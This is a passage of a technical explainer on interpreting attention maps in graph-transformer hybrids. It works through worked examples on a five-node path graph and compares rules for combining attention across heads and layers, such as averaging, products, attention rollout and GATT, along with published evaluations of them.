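# Reading attention maps of graph-transformer hybrids as evidence of what the model has learned

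## Graphs, attention and models that combine them

A graph-transformer hybrid is a neural network for data in the form of a graph, such as a molecule, a citation network or a set of linked web pages. It moves information between items in two ways. In message passing, each item collects information from the items directly linked to it. In global attention, the central operation of the transformer (the architecture behind large language models), each item can collect information from every other item. For each pair of items, the attention step computes an attention weight, the share between 0 and 1 that one item gives to the other when it collects information. Researchers arrange these weights in a square table called the attention map, draw it as a heat map, and often read it as evidence of what the model has learned. They dispute how much such a map can support, and the answer depends partly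 on how the model computes it.

### Graphs and message passing

A graph consists of nodes and edges that join pairs of nodes. In the citation network Cora, a common test set, the nodes are 2,708 scientific papers and the edges are 5,429 citations between them. Each node also has a feature vector, a list of numbers that describes it. In Cora, these numbers record which words occur in the paper. The running example here is a smaller graph of five nodes in a row, 1–2–3–4–5, with an edge between each node and the next.

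The adjacency matrix $A$ has a 1 in row $i$ and column $j$ if an edge joins nodes $i$ and $j$, and a 0 otherwise, so row 3 of the path graph reads 0, 1, 0, 1, 0. The hop distance between two nodes is the number of edges on the shortest path between them, which for nodes 1 and 5 is four. El, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Mechanistic Interpretability of Graph Transformers via Attention Graphs*, define the $k$-hop neighbourhood of a node as all nodes with a nonzero entry in its row of $A^k$. Those entries count walks of exactly $k$ steps, including walks that turn back, so a nonzero entry does not always mean a hop distance of $k$. Row 3 of $A^2$, for example, is 1, 0, 2, 0, 1, where the 2 counts the walks 3–2–3 and 3–4–3. The hop distance between two different nodes is the smallest $k$ for which their entry in $A^k$ is nonzero.

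A graph neural network computes a new vector for every node, layer by layer. *Transformers are Graph Neural Networks* (Joshi, 2025) describes one layer of message passing in three steps. The layer constructs a message from each neighbour to the node, combines the messages with an operation that ignores their order (a sum, mean or maximum), and updates the node's vector using the combined message and the vector's previous value. Each layer carries information across one edge, so in the path graph, information from node 5 first reaches node 1 at the fourth layer.

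*Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks* (Kipf and Welling, 2016) introduced the best-known simple case, the graph convolutional network (GCN). A GCN first adds a self-loop to every node, an edge from the node to itself, so that the node keeps part of its own information. Each layer then multiplies each neighbour's contribution by $1/\sqrt{d_i d_j}$, where $d_i$ and $d_j$ are the numbers of edges at the two nodes, including self-loops. These factors depend only on the graph, so the model computes them once, before training. Training adjusts only the matrix that transforms the features.

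### The attention formula

Attention replaces the fixed factors with weights that depend on the contents of the nodes. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, gave the form that transformers use:

$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

The layer multiplies each node's vector $h_i$ by three learned matrices to obtain a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$, which form the rows of $Q$, $K$ and $V$. The query stands for what a node looks for, the key for what it offers to be matched against, and the value for what it passes on. Written for a single node $i$, the formula becomes

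$$w_{ij}=\frac{\exp(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_{m\in S_i}\exp(q_i\cdot k_m/\sqrt{d_k})},\qquad z_i=\sum_{j\in S_i}w_{ij}\,v_j$$

where $S_i$ is the set of nodes to which node $i$ may attend. The dot product $q_i\cdot k_j$ is large when query and key point the same way. Dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$, the square root of the length of the key vectors, keeps the scores in a moderate range; without it, Vaswani and colleagues suspected, long vectors would give scores so large that training stalls. The softmax, the fraction on the left, turns the scores into positive weights that sum to 1. The output $z_i$ is the weighted average of the values.

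In a graph attention network (GAT) layer, the set $S_i$ contains only the neighbours of node $i$ and usually the node itself, while in a transformer layer it contains every node in the graph. Joshi writes out both cases, and the equations differ only in the range of the sum.

A programmer implements the local version by masking, which sets the score of every forbidden pair to minus infinity before the softmax. A score of zero would still give the pair weight, since $e^0=1$. Vaswani and colleagues used masking to stop a word from attending to later words.

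Suppose that on the path graph, the scores of node 3 for nodes 1 to 5 are 0, 1, 2, 1 and 0. A softmax over all five nodes gives weights of 0.07, 0.18, 0.50, 0.18 and 0.07. If a mask permits only nodes 2, 3 and 4, the same scores give weights of 0, 0.21, 0.58, 0.21 and 0. The mask raises node 3's weight on itself from 0.50 to 0.58 without changing any learned quantity or the ratios between the weights on permitted nodes.

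The original GAT differs from this account in how it scores a pair. Veličković, Cucurull and colleagues (2017), in *Graph Attention Networks*, used a small neural network in place of the dot product:

$$e_{ij}=\mathrm{LeakyReLU}\!\left(\mathbf{a}^{T}[\,Wh_i\,\|\,Wh_j\,]\right)$$

The GAT layer transforms both nodes with one shared matrix $W$, joins the two results end to end, multiplies them by a learned vector $\mathbf{a}$, and shrinks the outcome to a fifth of its size if it is negative. The softmax over the neighbourhood follows as before. The survey *Attention-Based Graph Neural Networks* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2023) lists seven common scoring functions, including the scaled dot product and the joined form. The choice of function affects the attention map. *How Attentive are Graph Attention Networks?* (2021) showed that the GAT's rule ranks the source nodes in the same order for every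 receiving node. Veličković and colleagues also described their layer in the way set out above, writing that in its most general form every node can attend to every other, and that the mask brings in the graph.

Both kinds of layer usually run several attention computations, called heads, in parallel. Each head has its own learned matrices and so produces its own map. In the transformer of Vaswani and colleagues, the encoder, which is the half that reads the input, had six layers with eight heads each, so it produced 48 maps for a single input sentence.

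### Three ways to build a hybrid

Stacking many layers of message passing tends to make the vectors of different nodes hard to tell apart (over-smoothing), and it squeezes information from a fast-growing number of distant nodes into vectors of fixed length (over-squashing). Global attention reaches any node in one step but ignores the edges. *Expressive Power of Graph Transformers via Logic* (Ahvonen, Funk and colleagues, 2026) calls a pure transformer of this kind a "bag-of-vertices" model. Such a model would process the path graph exactly as it would a ring or a star of the same five nodes.

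Designers can restore information about the graph in several ways. Positional encodings add numbers to each node's features that indicate its position in the graph. These numbers often come from the eigenvectors of the graph Laplacian, a matrix built from the edges and node degrees. An attention bias adds a term to the score of each pair of nodes before the softmax. One model that El and colleagues trained adds 1 divided by the hop distance. If the scores are otherwise equal, node 1 of the path graph gives node 2 about 2.1 times the weight it gives node 5, even before training.

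Hybrids go further and keep a full message-passing component. The oldest layout puts a graph network before a transformer. *Representing Long-Range Context for Graph Neural Networks with Global Attention* (Wu, Jain and colleagues, 2022) uses this layout in its model, GraphTrans.

Rampášek, Galkin and colleagues (2022), in *Recipe for a General, Powerful, Scalable Graph Transformer*, objected that the early graph layers could lose information that no later layer can recover. Their design, GraphGPS, runs both operations side by side in every layer:

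$$X_M=\mathrm{MPNN}(X,E,A),\qquad X_T=\mathrm{GlobalAttn}(X),\qquad X'=\mathrm{MLP}(X_M+X_T)$$

Here $X$ holds the node vectors and $E$ the edge features, MPNN is any message-passing layer, and MLP is a small two-layer network applied to each node separately. The layer adds the message-passing and attention outputs, so both operations in the next layer work on a mixture of the two. Only the message-passing part uses the edges and their features.

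SGFormer, from Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *SGFormer*, keeps the two branches apart until the end. One branch is a single layer of global attention with output $Z$, the other an ordinary graph network such as a GCN, and the model combines them once:

$$Z_O=(1-\alpha)\,Z+\alpha\,\mathrm{GN}(Z^{(0)},A)$$

The researcher chooses $\alpha$, which sets how much of the final vector comes from the attention branch. With $\alpha=0.8$, for instance, the attention output is multiplied by 0.2, however striking its map looks.

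Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Graph Transformers*, also describe models that alternate the two kinds of block and models that place the transformer first. The latter are common for proteins because pretrained protein transformers are available. Wang and Wu (2026), in *Exploring the Global-to-Local Attention Scheme in Graph Transformers*, also put attention first, arguing that global attention in the deep layers dilutes what the graph network has learned about the neighbourhood. They report no consensus on whether the parallel or the graph-network-first layout is better. *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026) finds that the design with a local and a global branch in every layer has held up well, and that the choice between message passing and graph transformers still depends more on the size of the graph than on any decisive difference in accuracy.

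### Which parts produce a map

A hybrid's attention map covers only the components that compute attention weights, and in many hybrids that is a minority of the model.

| Component | How it weights other nodes | Attention map |
|---|---|---|
| Graph convolution (GCN) | Fixed factors from node degrees | None |
| Graph attention network | Softmax over neighbours and self | One per head and layer, zero wherever there is no edge or self-loop |
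| Global softmax attention | Softmax over all nodes | One per head and layer, every cell above zero |
| Linear attention | Never computes the weights pair by pair | None, unless a researcher reconstructs it |
| Node-wise MLP | Does not mix nodes | None |

The entry for the GCN needs a qualification, because El and colleagues treat its fixed factors as a "sparse and constant" form of attention, and a researcher could draw them as a table. For the path graph, however, the first row of that table sums to 0.91 and the second to 1.07, so its entries are not shares. More importantly, training would not change the table. A GraphGPS model with a GCN in the local slot therefore has one set of maps, from its global attention. With a GAT in that slot, it has two sets, and it should be clear which one a figure shows.

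Linear attention exists because full attention maps become too large to compute and store. A global map for Cora has about 7.3 million cells per head and layer, whereas a GAT with self-loops fills fewer than 14,000 of them. The largest graph on which SGFormer ran has roughly 100 million nodes, so a full map would need about $10^{16}$ cells. Linear methods multiply keys and values first, so they never hold the table of pairs in memory. *k-Maximum Inner Product Attention for Graph Transformers* (2026) compares options for the global slot of GraphGPS, and some of them, such as Performer, are linear. Another, Exphormer, lets only some pairs of nodes attend to each other, so a layer called "global" does not always have a full map.

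An attention table can also be reconstructed for SGFormer, but it is not a softmax attention map. The table is $D^{-1}(I+\tfrac{1}{N}\tilde Q\tilde K^{T})$, where $I$ is the identity matrix, $N$ is the number of nodes, $\tilde Q$ and $\tilde K$ are rescaled queries and keys, and $D$ is a factor that makes each row sum to 1. Without a softmax, entries can be negative. The diagonal is bright because of the formula, in which the identity matrix adds 1 to every diagonal cell before the rescaling, while the learned term can add or subtract at most $1/N$ in any cell.

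### The map of a five-node path

The simplest maps are those in which learning plays no part. A baseline map is the map to expect without any learning of weights, for example with equal weight on every permitted node. For the path graph with local attention and self-loops it looks like this, with the receiving node in the row and the source node in the column:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
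| **1** | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **2** | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |
| **3** | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| **4** | 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| **5** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

With global attention, node 1 may collect from all five nodes, and so may every other:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 1/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 |
| **2** | 1/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 |
| **3** | 1/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 |
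| **4** | 1/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 |
| **5** | 1/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 |

The first layer produces exactly the maps in these tables if all five nodes carry identical features and the model uses no positional encoding or bias. Every score in a row is then the same, whatever values training has given to the query and key matrices.

A row shows where one node collects its information. Row 2 of the local map shows that node 2 gets a third of its information each from node 1, itself and node 3. Every row sums to 1, so checking the sums is the quickest way to tell which axis is which when a published figure does not label them.

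A column shows how much weight the other nodes place on one source node, and its sum is not fixed. In the local map, column 2 sums to 7/6 and column 1 to 5/6, because node 2 has two neighbours and node 1 has one. Better-connected nodes can therefore have somewhat brighter columns even with equal weights. The map is also not symmetric, because node 1's weight on node 2 is 1/2 and node 2's weight on node 1 is 1/3.

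The diagonal holds each node's attention weight on itself. These weights average 0.4 in the local map and 0.2 in the global one, a difference that does not come from training.

*How Does Attention Work in Vision Transformers?* (2023) sorts the heat maps of image models into mixtures of diagonal, horizontal, vertical and block patterns. The same terms are useful for graphs, but bands and blocks in a graph's map depend on the order in which the nodes are listed. That order is arbitrary, whereas the patches of an image come in a fixed order. The local map above has a band around its diagonal only because the node numbers follow the path. If the nodes were listed as 1, 3, 5, 2, 4, the diagonal would remain, but the rest of the band would scatter across the table. A vertical line would also remain, though possibly in a different column.

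### Four claims a map may be used to support

Suppose one head of a trained hybrid gives node 1 of the path graph attention weights of 0.10, 0.20, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.60 over nodes 1 to 5, so most of its attention goes to node 5, at the far end. Researchers draw four conclusions from numbers like these, and each needs its own evidence.

The map is enough to establish that this head, in this layer, placed a weight of 0.60 on node 5 for this input.

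The attention weight on node 5 does not by itself show that the node influenced the output. Yuan and colleagues treat the weight as influence when they define the entry $A_{ij}$ of the attention matrix as indicating "the influence" of one node's vector on another's. But the weight multiplies a value vector, and the map does not show how large that vector is. If node 5 has a weight of 0.6 and a value vector of length 0.1, while node 2 has a weight of 0.2 and a value vector of length 2, node 5 contributes 0.06 to the sum and node 2 contributes 0.40, nearly seven times as much. Later layers may then amplify or discard either contribution. Testing whether node 5 influenced the output requires an intervention, a deliberate change to the model's input, weights or internal values, made to see whether the output changes.

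A claim about learned structure applies to the model as a whole. It means that training has encoded a relation between the two ends of a path and that the model's outputs depend on that relation. Vaswani and colleagues made a similar claim when they wrote that many heads appear to show behaviour related to the syntactic and semantic structure of sentences. The weight of 0.60 is three times the baseline of 0.20, which is some initial evidence for such a claim. However, a model with random, untrained matrices also produces uneven maps, and one input is little evidence of a general relation. To support the claim, the pattern has to recur across inputs, exceed what an untrained model shows, and affect the output.

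The last claim is about why the model made a prediction, for instance that it assigned node 1 to a certain class because of node 5. Veličković and colleagues had a similar claim in mind when they suggested that analysing the learned weights "may lead to benefits in interpretability", as it had in machine translation. This claim is the hardest to support with an attention map, because it requires ruling out other routes to the same prediction. In a hybrid, message passing is always another possible route. After four layers of it, information from node 5 can reach node 1 along the edges without passing through the attention weights.

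## Combining heads and layers into one map

A published figure usually shows one combined map instead of the many a model produces. Any rule for merging the maps assumes something about how the heads and layers work together. Different rules can turn the same attention weights into maps that highlight different nodes.

### The mean over heads and layers

The simplest rule adds up all the maps and divides by their number:

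$$M_{\text{mean}}=\frac{1}{LH}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\sum_{h=1}^{H}M^{(\ell,h)}$$

The maps $M^{(\ell,h)}$ of each head $h$ in each layer $\ell$ can be averaged over all $H$ heads and $L$ layers to give a single map. Every row of the result still sums to 1, so it looks like any other attention map. Shin, Li and colleagues (2024) observed in *Faithful and Accurate Self-Attention Attribution for Message Passing Neural Networks* that research on explaining graph neural networks has rarely gone beyond this average.

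The mean gives every head equal importance, but models don't use their heads that way. In the hidden layers of a GAT, Veličković and colleagues concatenate the heads' outputs. Each head fills its own part of the node's new vector, and the next layer can give one part a large weight and another almost none. Only the final layer averages the heads, and it averages their outputs rather than their attention weights. Since each head transforms the nodes with its own matrix, averaging the attention weights would give the same result only if all the matrices were equal.

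Suppose node 3 of the path graph 1–2–3–4–5 collects information through two heads. In one model, the first head gives all its weight to node 2 and the second to node 4. In another, both heads split their weight evenly between nodes 2 and 4. Averaging the heads gives node 3 the row (0, 0.5, 0, 0.5, 0) in both models. But the first model passes on the two neighbours' values separately, so a later layer can compare them. The second passes on only mixtures, so no later layer can tell which neighbour had which features.

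Averaging can hide sharp attention. Entropy, which measures how evenly a row spreads its weight, is zero for each head of the first model but one bit for their mean. In general, an averaged row has at least the average entropy of the original rows, so averaging cannot make attention look sharper than it is in the typical head. A diffuse combined map is therefore weak evidence that the individual heads attend diffusely.

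### Multiplying across layers

Averaging over layers raises a separate problem. By the second layer, node 2's vector already contains information from every node it attended to in the first, so a second-layer weight on node 2 is a weight on that mixture of information.

Abnar and Zuidema measured how the connection between attention weights and the input weakens across layers in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (2020). They trained a transformer with six layers of eight heads to predict whether a sentence's missing verb should be singular or plural. They then replaced each word in turn with a placeholder and recorded how much the probability of the correct answer changed. Across 2,000 test sentences, the average rank correlation between these changes and the attention weights was 0.69 in the first layer and between −0.11 and 0.29 in the other five.

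Multiplying the layers' maps takes the mixing into account. The researcher first averages the heads within each layer to get $\bar M^{(\ell)}$, and then multiplies the results, with the last layer on the left:

$$M_{\text{prod}}=\bar M^{(L)}\,\bar M^{(L-1)}\cdots\bar M^{(1)}$$

With two layers, the entry for receiving node $i$ and source node $k$ is $\sum_j \bar M^{(2)}_{ij}\bar M^{(1)}_{jk}$. This multiplies the weight from $i$ to each intermediate node $j$ by the weight from $j$ to $k$ one layer earlier, then sums over $j$. El and colleagues build their attention graphs with this rule. For a GAT, the product of two layers reaches nodes two hops away, whereas the mean over layers is zero wherever the graph has no edge, however many layers the model has.

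The product would be exact if each layer only replaced every vector with a weighted average of the vectors from the layer below. Real layers also transform the values and apply non-linear functions, as El and colleagues acknowledge.

### Attention rollout

A transformer layer also has a residual connection, which adds the layer's input to the output of the attention step. Each node thereby keeps its own vector and adds to it what it has collected. Abnar and Zuidema included this route in a rule they called attention rollout. If $V$ holds the vectors that enter the layer, then $V+\bar M V=(\bar M+I)V$, where the identity matrix $I$ stands for the residual connection. Halving the sum makes the rows add up to 1 again, and the layers are then ready to multiply:

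$$M_{\text{roll}}=\hat M^{(L)}\cdots\hat M^{(1)},\qquad \hat M^{(\ell)}=0.5\,\bar M^{(\ell)}+0.5\,I$$

The three rules disagree even in a very simple case. Suppose that in both layers of a two-layer model, every node of the path graph gives all its weight to the next node, and node 5, which has no next node, gives it to itself. The row of node 1 in the combined map is then:

| Rule | Node 1 | Node 2 | Node 3 | Node 4 | Node 5 |
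|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Product | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Rollout | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |

For node 1, the mean of the two layers' attention maps points to node 2, one hop away, and their product points to node 3, two hops away. In rollout, information at each layer can either stay at a node or come from the next node, which gives four routes over two layers, each with a weight of 0.25. One route stays at node 1, two end at node 2, and one ends at node 3.

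The equal split between attention and residual connection is a convention. The actual balance depends on the lengths of the two vectors the layer adds, which an attention map does not contain. If the residual connection gets a share of 0.9, the row becomes 0.81, 0.18 and 0.01 over nodes 1 to 3, while a share of 0.1 makes it 0.01, 0.18 and 0.81. The hop distance at which the combined map is brightest can therefore depend on a number the researcher chose.

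Whether to add the identity matrix depends on the architecture. In a GAT layer without a residual connection, the self-loop weight already covers the node's own information, so the plain product of the attention matrices is the better match. The models of El and colleagues have residual connections, but their product leaves them out.

The product and rollout also inherit the assumption behind averaging heads. Multiplying two averaged maps is the same as averaging over every pairing of a second-layer head with a first-layer head, which treats each second-layer head as if it drew equally on all first-layer heads. Suppose a model without residual connections has two layers, each with a head A that always attends to the next node and a head B that always attends to the node itself. The product of the averaged maps again gives node 1 the row 0.25, 0.5, 0.25, with the most weight on node 2. But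 if second-layer head A uses only the output of first-layer head A, and second-layer head B uses only the output of first-layer head B, node 1 receives information from itself and node 3 but not from node 2.

Abnar and Zuidema averaged the heads "for simplicity." They also described a way to study a single head, which is to use that head's own map in the layer of interest and averaged maps only in the layers below.

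In their experiment with verbs, rollout up to the last layer had a rank correlation of 0.71 with the effect of replacing words, against 0.29 for the last layer's own weights. With input gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to small changes in each word's vector, the correlations were 0.54 and 0.46. The advantage almost disappeared for a DistilBERT language model trained to judge the sentiment of film reviews, where the correlations with gradients were 0.13 and 0.09. The verb task gives a map an unusually clear target because agreement usually depends on one word, the subject. The researchers advised caution because the method makes many simplifying assumptions.

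Attention flow treats the weights as the capacities of pipes and computes the largest possible flow from each input word. In the same tests, it did slightly better than rollout on gradients (0.61) and about the same on word replacement (0.70). However, the computation it needs grows with the fourth power of the number of nodes, which is about $5\times10^{13}$ for Cora.

Rollout is still used. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) applies it to image transformers, with the same equal split, because it follows the model's routing of information more closely than gradient-based methods do. According to the paper, rollout also does not depend on which class the model predicts. For a node classifier, the row of node 1 is therefore the same whether one asks why the model chose class A or why it rejected class B.

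Depth creates a further difficulty because repeated averaging makes the rows alike. Each row of a product is a weighted average of the rows of the product below it. In the path graph with equal local weights, the rows of nodes 1 and 5 don't overlap after one layer, but after two layers each has a sixth of its weight at node 3. Under global attention, all rows overlap after one layer.

Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026), in *Interior interpretability with attention rollout*, studied this effect in transformers that predict a person's age from 72 medical measurements, each represented by one token. They used the Dobrushin coefficient:

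$$\kappa(M)=\tfrac12\max_{i,k}\sum_j|M_{ij}-M_{kj}|$$

The coefficient equals 1 if some two rows have no source node in common, and 0 if all rows are identical. The rollout maps had a coefficient of 0.17 in models with three layers, 0.00076 with eleven and 0.0000015 with twenty. Prediction accuracy hardly changed across these depths. A map with a coefficient this close to 0 consists entirely of vertical lines, because every token appears to collect from the same sources in the same proportions. Biccari and colleagues stress that this pattern is not evidence of learning, since multiplying the layers' attention matrices can be enough to produce it.

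Training affected which lines in the rollout map were bright. The shared row differed from a uniform one by a total of 0.13 to 0.16 in trained models and by about 0.02 in models with random weights. These differences do not show that the brighter measurements mattered more to the prediction, and Biccari and colleagues did not test this by intervention.

### GATT and the tree of messages

The rules so far treat all cells of a map alike, although the prediction for one node uses only some of them. Shin and colleagues designed GATT, a rule for graph attention networks, to account for this by scoring the graph's edges separately for each target node.

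GATT starts from the target's computation tree. The root is the target node. Below it stand the nodes from which it collects information in the last layer, namely its neighbours and itself. Below each of those stand the nodes from which it collected one layer earlier, and so on down to the input. The same edge can occur at several places in the tree. GATT takes the attention weight at each occurrence, multiplies it by all the weights on the way up to the root, and adds the results. For a target $v$ and an edge that carries information from node $j$ to node $i$, the score is

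$$\phi^{v}_{ij}=\sum_{m=1}^{L}\left[M^{(L)}\cdots M^{(m+1)}\right]_{vi}M^{(m)}_{ij}$$

The bracketed term is the product of the maps above layer $m$, and for the last layer it is the identity matrix. It measures how much of what node $i$ holds after layer $m$ reaches the target. The scores for one target, summed over all edges including self-loops, equal the number of layers.

Shin and colleagues give the example of an edge from node 40 to node 27 in a two-layer GAT. The edge has a weight of 0.9 in the first layer and 0.25 in the last. Information that crosses it in the first layer must still pass through node 27's self-loop in the last layer, which also has a weight of 0.25, so the edge's score is $0.25+0.9\times0.25=0.475$. The mean of the edge's two weights is 0.575, which doesn't account for the self-loop.

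The mean also includes weights that cannot affect the prediction for the target node. Node 70 is two hops from node 27, by way of node 40, so the edge from 70 to 40 can affect the prediction for node 27 only through its first-layer weight. The edge's second-layer weight changes node 40 too late for node 27 to receive the change, yet the mean counts both weights equally.

#### Tests on seven real graphs

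To see which score better matches the model's behaviour, Shin and colleagues trained single-head GATs with two and three layers on four citation networks (Cora, Citeseer, Pubmed and the much larger Arxiv, with 169,343 papers) and three networks of university web pages (Cornell, Texas and Wisconsin). They picked 100 target nodes at random in each graph. For every edge that could affect a target, they set the attention score before the softmax to zero and ran the model again.

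They recorded how far the probability of the originally predicted class fell, how much the entropy of the output changed, and whether the predicted class changed. They correlated the first two with the edge scores. For the third, they used the AUROC, the chance that an edge whose reduction changes the class scores higher than one whose reduction does not. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Each cell below gives the value for GATT, then the value for the plain mean.

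| Dataset | Fall in probability, 2 layers | Fall in probability, 3 layers | Change of class, 2 layers | Change of class, 3 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 0.85 / 0.18 | 0.86 / 0.10 | 0.98 / 0.73 | 0.99 / 0.71 |
| Citeseer | 0.85 / 0.31 | 0.87 / 0.21 | 0.98 / 0.92 | 0.99 / 0.90 |
| Pubmed | 0.88 / 0.16 | 0.85 / 0.06 | 0.99 / 0.88 | 1.00 / 0.89 |
| Arxiv | 0.78 / 0.08 | 0.77 / 0.05 | 0.99 / 0.85 | 1.00 / 0.83 |
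| Cornell | 0.81 / 0.34 | 0.72 / 0.31 | 0.95 / 0.74 | 0.93 / 0.69 |
| Texas | 0.78 / 0.37 | 0.69 / 0.24 | 0.87 / 0.68 | 0.92 / 0.71 |
| Wisconsin | 0.69 / 0.26 | 0.76 / 0.30 | 0.90 / 0.71 | 0.90 / 0.69 |

The correlations with the change in entropy were similar, from 0.61 to 0.86 for GATT and from 0.05 to 0.38 for the mean. Random scores had correlations close to zero. Because there was only one head, these results isolate the effect of averaging over layers. That averaging is not enough to interpret a GAT, even though the weights contain information about which edges matter.

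#### Tests with a known answer

Shin and colleagues used two artificial tasks to allow a comparison with the correct explanation. In the Infection task, a few nodes in a random graph of 5,000 are infected, and the model must predict how many hops each other node is from the nearest infected one. The correct explanation is the path from that infected node to the target. They scored only targets with a single shortest path, which left 974 for the three-layer models. In BA-Shapes, 80 house-shaped groups of five nodes are attached to a random graph of 300 nodes. The model must tell whether a node belongs to the top, middle or bottom of a house or to the base graph, and the edges of the house count as the explanation.

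The AUROC now measures how well the scores separate the edges of the correct explanation from the rest. For a three-layer GAT, GATT reached 0.998 on Infection and 0.959 on BA-Shapes, compared with 0.879 and 0.798 for the mean. Shin and colleagues also ran seven explanation methods that do not use attention weights, and none beat GATT on Infection. FastDnX, which explains a simpler copy of the model, did better than GATT on BA-Shapes, with 0.992, but scored only 0.657 on Infection.

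The mean failed most strikingly with GATv2, a variant of the GAT that can rank source nodes differently for each receiving node. A three-layer GATv2 reached 99.9 percent test accuracy on the Infection task, but the mean of its attention weights scored 0.472, slightly worse than guessing. GATT scored 0.863 with the same weights.

#### How far the results reach

GATT's advantage is less consistent in models other than the original GAT. For GATv2 on the seven real graphs, GATT's correlation with the fall in probability was only 0.03 to 0.27, and on Wisconsin with three layers both the mean and random scores did slightly better. On Cora, the correlations were 0.17 and 0.12 for a model that computes attention with the scaled dot product, as transformers do. GATT still predicted changes of class well in most of these models. Shin and colleagues attribute the difference to the GAT's fixed ranking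 of source nodes, which makes its weights more predictable.

Even for the GAT, a high correlation can depend on a few important edges. On Arxiv with two layers, the ordinary correlation was 0.78, but the rank correlation, which measures how well the order of all the edges matches, was 0.26.

It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from learned attention. In one comparison, Shin and colleagues dropped the multiplication along the path and summed each edge's weights over all its occurrences in the tree. On Cora with two layers, this raised the correlation from 0.18 for the plain mean to 0.77, compared with 0.85 for GATT. Much of the improvement therefore comes from counting the right occurrences, which depend on the graph. With three layers, the simplified method reached only 0.64, compared with 0.86 for GATT, so the multiplication matters more in deeper models. None of the comparisons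 applies GATT to a map with equal weights, which would show how much the learned weights add beyond the shape of the tree.

The intervention also has a weakness, because setting an edge's score to zero does not mask the edge. If the original score was negative, the change increases the edge's weight.

For models with several heads, Shin and colleagues averaged the heads before applying GATT. With three layers, going from one head to eight lowered GATT's correlation from 0.86 to 0.70 on Cora and from 0.85 to 0.60 on Pubmed. Averaging may not have caused these drops. When they kept only one of four heads in each layer, the choice of head made almost no difference, so they concluded that the heads had probably learned similar weights. This evidence is indirect, because two different maps can get the same score.

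Summing GATT's scores over all target nodes extends it to the classification of whole graphs. On MUTAG, a set of molecules labelled by whether they cause mutations, the AUROC for changes of class was 0.87, against 0.47 for the mean. On a set of hospital contact networks the difference was small, 0.60 against 0.57.

Shin and colleagues left graph transformers out of their study. Under global attention, every node attends to every other node in every layer, so the tree no longer separates near edges from distant ones. The formula still works, but its scores depend entirely on the attention weights. In a hybrid, the tree would also have to include the message-passing edges.

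### Averaging over inputs

Some figures also average maps over many inputs. This is valid if each row and column refers to the same thing in every input. Biccari and colleagues could average their rollout maps over all test subjects because each token always stood for the same measurement, such as albumin or glucose. Maps from repeated runs on a fixed graph such as Cora can also be averaged, because each node always stands for the same paper.

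Averaging attention maps across molecules can mislead, because the third atom listed in one molecule has no particular relation to the third atom listed in another. For example, suppose a head always gives all its weight to the middle node of a three-node path. If the file lists the middle node second, the map has ones in the second column and zeros elsewhere. If two more copies of the graph list it first and third, the column of ones moves accordingly. The average of the three maps is 1/3 in every cell, which looks like a head with no preference, although the head gave all its weight to the middle node each time. A further problem is that graphs of different sizes have maps with different numbers of rows.

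A researcher can still average quantities that do not depend on node numbering, such as the weight that nodes give to themselves, the weight at each hop distance, or the weight that carbon atoms give to oxygen atoms. In the three-node example, the average weight on the middle node is correctly 1.

### What to report beside a combined map

To judge a combined map, a reader needs to know how it was made, starting with the rule for combining heads and layers, including the order of the steps and the weight given to the residual connection.

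The correlation between heads indicates whether averaging them was reasonable, but it depends on which cells are included. Suppose two GAT heads give a node's three permitted sources the weights 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2, 0.2, 0.6. The correlation is −0.5 over these three cells but +0.64 over a full row of a graph the size of Cora, because the mask sets the other 2,705 cells to zero in both heads. For a GAT, the correlation should therefore be calculated over permitted cells only.

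Global attention has no such mask, but two heads can disagree completely and still have a correlation near zero. If each head gives all its weight to a single node, and never the same node as the other, their correlation over $n$ nodes is $-1/(n-1)$, which is −0.0004 for Cora. El and colleagues averaged heads partly because they found no negative correlations, which is weak support for averaging in large graphs. In *Towards interpretability of local and global attention in urban spatial graphs*, Carotti (2025) found heads with zero or negative correlation in a hybrid and replaced the plain mean with a rule that accounts for correlation.

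Per-head maps show differences between heads that the mean hides. If there are too many to print, a second map can show the standard deviation of each cell across heads. In the example with node 3, the standard deviation at nodes 2 and 4 is 0.5 for the two decided heads and 0 for the two undecided ones, so it distinguishes two models whose combined maps are identical. Variation across training runs is also informative. When Biccari and colleagues trained the same model from three random starting points, rollout's rankings of the 72 measurements had average correlations of about 0.65 to 0.80.

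Finally, the baseline map has to be combined by the same rule as the learned one. For two GAT layers with equal weights on the path graph, the product gives node 3 the row 0.11, 0.22, 0.33, 0.22, 0.11. The weight peaks at the node itself and falls with distance, even though the model has learned nothing. Abnar and Zuidema describe a similar bias in language models where each word can attend only to earlier ones. Rollout is then biased toward the first words of the text, and they recommend correcting for the positions each word can attend to.

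## Diagonal and local patterns, and the comparison with graph attention networks

Researchers who study hybrids often place a hybrid's heat map beside that of a GAT. The GAT's map shows a bright diagonal with scattered points around it, while the hybrid's attention weight is spread across the whole map. Most of this contrast exists before training, so it is weak evidence that the GAT has learned local relations and the hybrid long-range ones.

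### Where the diagonal comes from

A GAT's mask sets every cell without an edge or self-loop to zero, and the softmax makes every other cell positive. A GAT with random weights therefore has the same pattern of zero and nonzero cells as a trained one. The diagonal is filled because every node has a self-loop, and without self-loops it would be empty, however much each node's own features matter to the task.

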